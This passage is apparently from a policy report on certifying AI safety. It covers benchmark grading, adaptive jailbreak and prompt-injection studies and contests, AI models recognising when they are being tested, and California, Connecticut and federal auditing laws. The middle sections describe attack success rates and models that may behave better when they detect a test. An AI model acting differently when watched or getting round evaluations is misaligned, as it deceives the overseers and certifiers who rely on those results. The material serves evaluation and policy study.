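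Contractors supplied prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from this pool. Developers can use one, the practice set, to look for faults. MLCommons keeps the other, the official set, secret and uses it for grading. It also holds prompts in reserve to rotate in and check whether a system does worse on them.

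MLCommons uses a panel of AI models to label each response as violating the rules or not, and people check a small share of the labels. It does not reveal which models are on the panel, because a developer with a copy of the panel could use it to block exactly the responses that would lose marks. The panel is designed to miss as few violations as possible, so it also flags many harmless responses.

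A system's score, *S*, is the percentage of its responses that violate the rules. Most grades depend on how that compares with a reference score:

*S** = *S* ÷ *S*(reference)

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
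| Very Good | *S** of 0.5 or less |
| Good | *S** between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | *S** from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | *S** of 3 or more |

If the reference score is 2 per cent, a system with 120 violations in 12,000 responses (1 per cent) earns Very Good. If the small models used to set that score later improve to 0.5 per cent, the same system drops to Fair. The standard therefore rises as the field improves, unlike a crash test that stays the same until every car passes it.

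MLCommons also has rules against gaming the test. A developer may not advertise a grade for a system that differs from the one tested, as Qihoo 360 did with its antivirus awards, and may not train a system simply to refuse the topics in the test. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban.

The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful material directly and one who knows basic ways to mislead a chatbot. Neither changes approach after a refusal. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular system would get "a substantially higher unsafe rate". In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 per cent by adapting them over fewer than five rounds. Keeping the official prompts secret does not solve this problem, because they come from the same pool as the practice prompts and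 use the same kinds of approach.

### Twelve defences, before and after

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to break its safety rules. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn it against its user. Most of the defences' creators had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When attackers studied each defence and kept revising their attacks, the success rate was above 90 per cent against most of the defences.

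| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded in fixed tests | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, did better than most defences but still let through 71 per cent of attacks. Keeping a defence's workings secret gave limited protection. Attackers beat another defence, MELON, 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked and 95 per cent of the time when they knew.

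Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On selected tasks, the fixed attacks never succeeded, an adaptive automated attacker succeeded on 69 per cent, and the human attackers collectively succeeded on all of them.

Part of the gap arises because a fixed test typically makes one attempt at each task, while an adaptive attacker makes many. The researchers also gave the attacker a lot of computing power and sometimes showed it a filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. The second set of figures therefore overstates how often an ordinary user would succeed, but banks and hospitals need to worry more about attackers who can keep trying.

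Later studies found the same pattern with newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded at a meaningful rate against most defences that had stopped fixed attacks. It also found that fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so even a useless defence added to that model could get a nearly perfect score. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the defences that looked strongest in fixed tests failed up to 50 per cent of the time once attackers adapted.

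*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that survived was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets out in 15,000 attacks. This resembles Anderson's exception for systems whose critical part is small enough to check thoroughly. However, a filter on outgoing text would not stop an AI system from deleting a file.

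### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run large public contests with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Participants attack *AI agents*, models that can use tools and take actions, in simulated settings such as shops and clinics. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the contest held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers one held in late 2025.

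| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the rates are not comparable because the second contest covered only prompt injection, and attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. In the first contest, held in spring, attackers beat every system in every scenario. In the second, they beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and 8.5 per cent of attempts against it succeeded. They beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of those scenarios, and 0.5 per cent of attempts against it succeeded.

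Attacks often worked on more than one system. After the spring contest, the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks against 19 systems, including some that had not taken part. One attack was enough to succeed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, depending on the system, and for most systems, ten were enough in nearly all scenarios. An attacker can therefore develop a method on one company's product and use it on another's.

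A library of known attacks is least informative about the strongest systems. In the later contest, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other system between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, but none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest systems, worked on Opus 4.5. A certifier that tested only with the Qwen3 VL attacks would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people were beating it in the same contest.

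These results are already out of date. Gray Swan held five more rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In June, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. By autumn, attacks saved from the contests worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, 2026).

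Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether those models were really secure. They had teams of AI agents search for new attacks in 100 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted the attacks. The weaker attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the stronger one used Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, up to 320 tries |
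|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

An examiner with only the weaker attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 scenarios suggests a true failure rate of at most about 3 per cent, but that margin allows only for bad luck in choosing the scenarios, not for a better attacker. The stronger attacker raised the failure rate to 13 per cent, and to 34 per cent with more tries.

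The figures overstate the danger to customers in some respects. Google switched off the defences it normally places around its models, and the attackers only had to trigger an irrelevant action, such as logging a health reading, which could be harmless. The comparison between attackers still holds because both faced the same conditions.

### Measuring security in expert hours

If attackers can break almost every system with enough effort, buyers learn very little from a pass/fail result. Examiners can instead report how much effort a break took, much as laboratories score the attack potential needed to break a smartcard.

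The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its specialists take to find a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works across many kinds of harmful request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours between two models released about six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its team still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a pass/fail test would have failed both models without showing the improvement.

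Measuring how long a model takes to jailbreak can also reveal where its protection is weak. Davies said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the gains in protection to developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in difficulty between models.

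In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. For Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000.

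These measures depend heavily on who does the testing. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This can be true alongside FAR.AI's finding, which covers only what its own testers could find below a certain cost. In the late 2025 contest, several systems might have looked safer without one participant, who contributed all the attacks in the most versatile group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine systems.

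An attack search may also fail because the attacker is weak, not because the system is robust. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection with an existing adaptive attack tool, but against most set-ups the tool never found a starting point to build on. The paper does not present this as evidence that the defence is robust, and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

Luck adds to the uncertainty. Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, so that the time to the first one varies randomly. A single 7-hour search would then be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average time of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If the 10-minute and 7-hour figures each came from one search, the true improvement could be anything from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. Using several independent teams would narrow the range, but each team needs scarce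 experts. The spring contest ran for a month and offered $171,800 in prizes.

Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues found that a successful attack often failed when they tried it again on the same system, because a model can respond differently to identical text. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams keep their automated attackers private for fear of misuse. The one reproducible public tool they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model, while their own attacker succeeded in 6. A certifier could keep a fixed set of tests for comparing products, add a timed adaptive attack, and report the two results separately.

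### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This evaluation awareness matters most when examiners test what a model would do on its own initiative, such as whether it would deceive its users.

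Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 conversations from tests and 333 from real use. For each one, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the conversation was a test, and scored the conversation by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The AUROC calculated from these scores is the chance that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest among the company's models. Newer models have come out since.

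The figures depend on the method. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, could lower the result by up to 0.08. Models also rated conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by other models, so the mixture of real conversations affected the ranking. Asking a model directly probably shows the most it can do, since it may never consider the question unprompted. But a model might also conceal its ability, and nobody has ruled that out.

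Examiners can also look for signs that a model notices, unprompted, that it is being tested. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic document reporting that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. A model that makes no such remark may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, a simple statistical classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. This is some evidence that the models notice tests, but the classifier may have picked up differences in wording or format that the model never connects with being tested.

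### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model that behaves even slightly differently when it detects a test could badly distort a certificate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real situations for tests, examiners will measure a failure rate of 2 per cent, while users will experience a rate of 8 per cent. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that treats a simulation as having no consequences may behave worse there than in real use.

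Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models behaved differently on safety tests after researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with awareness. These experiments show that awareness can affect behaviour, but they don't measure how large the effect is in an ordinary evaluation.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects" so far. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from the model's own developer and covers only one model.

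Models' awareness of being tested has already made some tests unusable. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it did not publish full results from one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. The suite put models in extreme situations, for example to see whether they would commit blackmail, but it consisted of many variants of three stories. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, so although a certificate based on the suite could have reported excellent behaviour, Anthropic did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

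### What withheld tests can fix

*Contamination* occurs when test items or their answers get into a model's training data. A contaminated model can do well because it has seen the questions, even if it cannot tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is different because it can let a model recognise a test even when the test is new.

Contamination may be inflating some results. The website Failure First summarises a study of ten models that screen for unsafe text. The best model's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on a public benchmark to 33.8 per cent on new attacks. The summary attributes the fall to contamination, but the fall alone does not prove this, because the new attacks may simply have been harder.

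AILuminate's practice and official prompt sets allow a cleaner check of whether a system has learned the practice prompts. MLCommons drew both sets at random from one pool, so a system that has not learned the practice prompts should do about equally well on each. If a system had 60 violations on the practice set and 120 on the official set, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

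Withheld tests therefore work well against contamination and tuning to known items, as long as they stay secret. To test some systems, MLCommons has to send its prompts through the developer's online service, where the developer could record them, as Tencent could with antivirus tests. Reserve prompts help, but a certifier has to keep replacing them.

Keeping tests secret does much less to prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. On some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models gave answers indicating a test more than 83 per cent of the time on average. Li and colleagues recommend that examiners publish such figures beside the safety results, so that readers know how easily a model could have recognised the test.

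Examiners can also start from real conversations and have the model under test write the next reply. This makes the setting more natural but doesn't remove every clue. When Li and colleagues replaced the last few messages, models still responded differently depending on which company's model had written the rest.

Keeping a fixed test suite secret does not make it an adaptive attack. Gray Swan's recurring contests bring in people who adapt, new scenarios and new models, but their settings are still simulations, and a model might recognise those too.

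## AI safety certificates now sold and written into law

Many companies already pay outsiders to examine their AI systems, according to CIO Dive. Fathom, an American group that campaigns for independent verification of AI, describes the range of services in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Some firms attack a system to find where it breaks. Others bring in doctors, hiring managers or insurance adjusters to judge how well it would work in their field, or sell software that lets a company run its own tests. Two certificates now on sale, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, are based on quite different kinds of work.

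### What companies can buy

ISO and IEC, the organisations behind the liveness standard, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews that an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider how they could affect people, choose controls and check that the controls work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons.

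The standard sets no limit on how often a model may misbehave, and the organisation largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks twice. If the company has recorded the risk, a manager has accepted it under the written procedure, and a review is scheduled, an auditor could find all of this in order.

The company chooses and pays the certifier, since ISO does not issue certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits. Customers see the certificate and its scope, which may cover only part of the business, but the certifier normally shares the audit report only with the company. A developer that releases a model every two months would release 18 during the life of one certificate, which would remain accurate because it does not cover the models.

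An audit of management can find problems that a product test would miss, such as the tight schedules behind Daihatsu's altered crash tests. But TÜV Rheinland's approval of a quality system did not prevent the breast implant fraud. A customer who wants to know how a model behaves also needs other evidence.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the AIUC-1 certification for AI agents in 2025. It combines written controls, in areas such as security, data protection and reliability, with technical tests of the agent. The agent's maker hires an AIUC-approved auditor. Under AIUC's original rules, the certificate lasts a year, the maker must repeat the tests at least every quarter, and AIUC revises its published requirements quarterly.

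Quarterly testing is much closer to the pace of the technology than a three-year cycle, though a maker that updates its agent weekly would still release about 13 versions between tests. Frequent tests also aren't adaptive if the testers run the same prompts every quarter. A customer should ask how many attempts the testers made and whether they changed their methods when an attack failed.

AIUC also arranges insurance for certified agents. A certifier that has to pay when a certified product causes harm has a reason to be strict that iBeta and TRUSTe lacked. That reason is weaker if other insurers pay most of the claims while AIUC earns money from every new customer, which would put AIUC in a similar position to an ordinary certifier.

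### SB 813: voluntary verifiers in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designating IVOs, and the procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers may have no designated IVO to hire for another year.

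An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, and manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The law does not restrict the company's choice of IVO.

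A ban on result-based fees prevents only the most obvious conflict of interest. An IVO could charge the same fee whatever its report concludes and still know that critical reports lose clients, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. The agency can address this in its conflict-of-interest criteria, but the law does not specify how.

No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury could therefore hear about the audit and decide how much it proves.

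The public may not learn much from the scheme, because the law does not require an IVO to publish what it found about any model. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance, funding and application. The listed grounds for suspension do not include harm caused by a model the IVO approved, though they do cover the IVO's competence, which such harm might call into question.

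Descriptions of SB 813 often confuse the law with its drafts. The bill was originally about how long occupational therapists should keep records. After its sponsors turned it into an AI bill, one version had the state Attorney General approve private certifiers and gave developers of certified systems a defence against liability. A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so an injured person would have had to prove that a certified developer had been careless. By June 2026 the bill had dropped the liability provisions and instead created a seven-member commission to write safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The law that Newsom signed contains neither the commission nor the presumption.

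Dropping the presumption gave developers less reason to seek verification, so fewer may do so. But keeping it would have made a lenient certificate valuable, especially to the developers most likely to be sued, much as TRUSTe's seal appealed to dubious websites.

### AB 1405: rules for AI auditors

The companion law regulates the people who perform *covered AI audits*. Both laws define these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An attempt to jailbreak a model would probably fall outside this definition if the state did not require it.

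Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The independence rules are more detailed than those in SB 813:

- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
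- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or operated for the client.
- Someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months, with material responsibility for the matter under audit, may not join the audit team.
- A member of the team may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

The second rule matters because the same firm may sell both testing software and audits. The last rule is weaker than it was in an earlier draft, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The law would let them apply as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to do that has a reason to please the client during the audit, even without mentioning a job.

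Accountants and accounting firms with a valid California licence or permit can meet these independence rules by following their own profession's rules. If the agency finds that an accountant or firm has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, and their profession has long experience of independence problems. But knowing about financial controls does not make someone good at attacking a language model. The law separately requires other auditors to have a team whose members together have the necessary skills.

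Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must cover the scope, results, faults and suggested remedies. It must also state what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in its access. Such a statement would have helped buyers of IBM's 4758, whose certificate did not cover the software. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the bill does not require either of them to publish it.

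The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a more open arrangement that Anthropic has proposed. A developer of advanced AI would regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. The review would state whether the evaluator disagreed with the report's main conclusions and whether the deletions in its public version were justified. The developer would still choose the evaluator and could protect confidential details, but it generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing concerns.

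AB 1405 lets auditors register without passing a test of competence, so registration is not accreditation. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and the agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register. All advertisements for covered audits must show the auditor's registration number, which customers may mistake for official approval. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement, but people who see only the advertisement will miss that statement.

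The laws' immediate effect will be limited, since California did not require independent audits of AI systems when the committee wrote its analysis in July 2026. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

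### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's legislature approved a trial of the IVO model in spring 2026 as part of House Bill 5222, now Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Some reports still cite section 33 of another bill, SB 5, which this provision replaced. Fathom describes the scheme as voluntary. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), it runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, and the state's consumer protection commissioner may approve up to five IVOs.

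Applicants have to be more specific than in California. For each risk, an applicant must define an acceptable level, propose a way to measure the risk, set a target, and explain how it will check that verified models keep meeting the target. An applicant concerned with privacy might propose that a chatbot reveal personal data in no more than one in 100,000 conversations. The state could later compare that limit with how often verified chatbots reveal personal data.

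The applicant still writes the target, and has a commercial reason to choose one that its future clients can meet. Vendors of certified chips similarly write their own security targets. Connecticut's commissioner can at least reject an application, and the scheme's success may depend on whether the department has staff who can tell a demanding target from an easy one.

An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, use or setting, and for suspending the verification if necessary. iBeta's liveness letters include no such requirement. The commissioner can remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material weakness in its methods.

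A developer may use its verification as evidence in its defence only if a private person sues it for injury or property damage, and only about the specific risks that the IVO's approved programme covers. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. It cannot use the verification to defend itself against the attorney general or a state agency.

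The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and approving the IVOs will take some of that time. The evaluators should be able to count how many developers took part and perhaps compare rates of common harms such as privacy breaches, but they are very unlikely to learn whether the scheme prevents rare disasters.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require the biggest developers to undergo outside examination. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day and nothing since. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

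The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. The money counts are totals over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who is included | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None, but must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit |
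| Very large | Has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Annual audit and a licensed IVO |

A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law might not cover some of those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

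Every large developer would have to publish a safety framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The annual audit would check whether the developer had followed its framework, while an IVO would judge whether the framework, and the developer's safety work in general, was good enough. A developer could therefore pass the audit every year by following a weak framework, and only the very largest developers would face the IVO's more demanding review.

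A very large developer would have to give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavourable findings. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to issue a new report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days.

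Developers would have to publish each report, with deletions to protect things such as trade secrets and security. Unlike an iBeta letter, the report would describe the examiner's methods and any limits on the examiner's access. The Under Secretary could review deletions that officials considered excessive.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the bill still lacks contemporaneous records and truly independent verification, so oversight would begin too late. Without contemporaneous records, an examiner who arrives after a model's release has to reconstruct what the developer knew beforehand. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep the material behind each assessment for five years, but this requirement does not ensure that records are made at the time.

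### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would judge developers on *catastrophic risk*, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. It would not cover a chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to 1,000 people one at a time, because the deaths would not result from a single incident.

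The developer must reduce such risks enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh them, taking account of how likely and how large both are. In the simplest case, with expected benefits *B* and a single possible catastrophe that would cost *c* and has probability *q*, the model passes if

*B* > *q* × *c*

Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes the test if the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. If the expected benefits double, the permitted chance doubles to 10 per cent. The test has no fixed upper limit on risk, unlike a liveness test that caps the share of attacks that can succeed.

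Regulators have good reason to weigh benefits, because looking only at risk might lead them to block a model that would save many more lives than it endangered. But this version of the test could let a developer leave out a cheap safeguard. If the model in the example had a 2 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass. A safeguard that cost $10 million and halved the chance would prevent $10 billion of expected loss, yet the model would not need it to pass. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe may also receive few of the model's benefits.

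The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure *q* very precisely. If one IVO thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent and another thinks it is 10 per cent, their estimates of the expected loss are $1 billion and $100 billion, and they will reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Both could defend their estimates. A developer free to choose would prefer the first IVO.

### What would keep the IVOs honest

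Very large developers would choose their own IVOs. The Under Secretary could license an IVO only after finding that it had shown its independence from the AI industry, and would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. It is unclear how an organisation that earns all its income from AI developers could meet that condition. Very few companies would be big enough to need an IVO, and an IVO with two clients would lose half its income if either left. Section 5, which governs verification, does not limit how long a developer can keep the same IVO or how easily it can replace one.

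Other provisions would have the opposite effect. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified did not meet the test, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable fault so that whatever goes wrong is already in a report.

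The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce or check an IVO's findings. Similar re-measurement helped make auditors in Gujarat more honest, but the bill does not require that a fixed share of findings be checked again or that a different IVO do the checking. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

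The bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from an IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even for deliberate wrongdoing. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one lawsuit could destroy them. But the protection also removes a financial penalty for carelessness, so any penalty would have to come from the licensing system.

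The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning the transparency, auditing or verification of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names three state laws as examples of what this provision targets, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The New York law requires developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but a Fathom writer says in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that it leaves them "grading their own homework". SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

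### The case for competing private verifiers

Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act draw on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls *regulatory markets*. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to account for the results. The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version called *private governance*, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned it into model legislation. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out this history before criticising the idea. (LawAI is the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation.)

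Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers can work more closely with the technology, hire specialists and change their tests without waiting for a new law. The history of crash tests gives this some support, as IIHS, a private body, has repeatedly introduced harder tests.

Fathom proposes that IVOs assess matters such as child safety, privacy and whether people can control a system, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. In return, a verified developer would receive a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care. Early drafts of SB 813 had a similar provision, which was later dropped.

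The Fathom writer in the Washington Examiner calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves", which makes the current proposals sound better than they are. Insurers fund IIHS, whereas developers would pay the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would also have IVOs assess a developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, and it leaves the minimum requirements for testing to later regulations. An IVO could use its access to the developer's systems to run a demanding test, but the bill itself does not require one.

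Competition will improve safety only if the government can tell good IVOs from bad ones. It probably can for common harms. If chatbots approved by one IVO leak personal data five times as often as those approved by another, a year of complaints should reveal the difference. For catastrophes, it may never have enough evidence. Suppose each model approved by a careless IVO has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each model approved by a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. After each IVO has overseen 20 models for a year, the careless one has about an 82 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 98 per cent for the careful one. The government would most likely see two clean records, and developers might prefer whichever IVO was cheaper and asked fewer questions.

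### Hired referees or insurers

LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, so certifiers with strict standards could lose business. This objection applies to SB 813, because IVOs in California can take payment from the companies they assess. LawAI's essay, published before Newsom signed the bill, wrongly reports that it had failed and describes a liability shield for developers that is not in the final law.

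LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a danger would risk its own money. In a separate piece, LawAI explains why insurers often act as private regulators. Insurers that find ways to reduce risk can offer cheaper policies and win more customers, and they profit from any further reduction after selling a policy. Car insurers, for example, support safety training and use devices that record how customers drive.

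A developer would still choose its insurer and might look for a lenient one. But a lenient insurer charges too little for the risks it takes on and eventually loses money, while a lenient certifier may simply gain clients. Insurer-funded crash tests are an encouraging precedent.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers do not know which AI models their customers use, how customers control them, or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers therefore cannot set prices that account for adverse selection or for customers who take more risks once insured. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed ways to verify customers' security.

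CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank) mainly describes cover for businesses that use AI. An insurer might learn much more about a frontier developer, because it would have only a few such customers and could refuse cover until the developer opened its records. That would be easier if the law required insurance. Insurers would still need people who could understand what they found, and would compete with developers to hire them.

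Insurance also works poorly for the largest losses. If a policy pays at most *L*, the insurer's expected claim from a catastrophe that costs *c* and has probability *q* is

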